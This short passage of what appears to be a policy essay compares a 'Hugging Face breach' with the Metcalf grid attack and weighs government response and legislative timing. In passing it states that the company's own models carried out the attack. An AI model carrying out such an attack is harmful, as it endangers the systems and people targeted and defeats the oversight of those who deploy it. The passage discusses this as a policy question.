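The Hugging Face breach is also a little like Metcalf, because both were real attacks that exposed a weakness without killing anyone. But Metcalf's attackers were people, and the utility had every reason to want the government's help against them. In the Hugging Face case, the government would have been giving orders to the company whose models carried out the attack. Congress took 32 months after Metcalf to pass the grid law, and by early December 2026 less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach.
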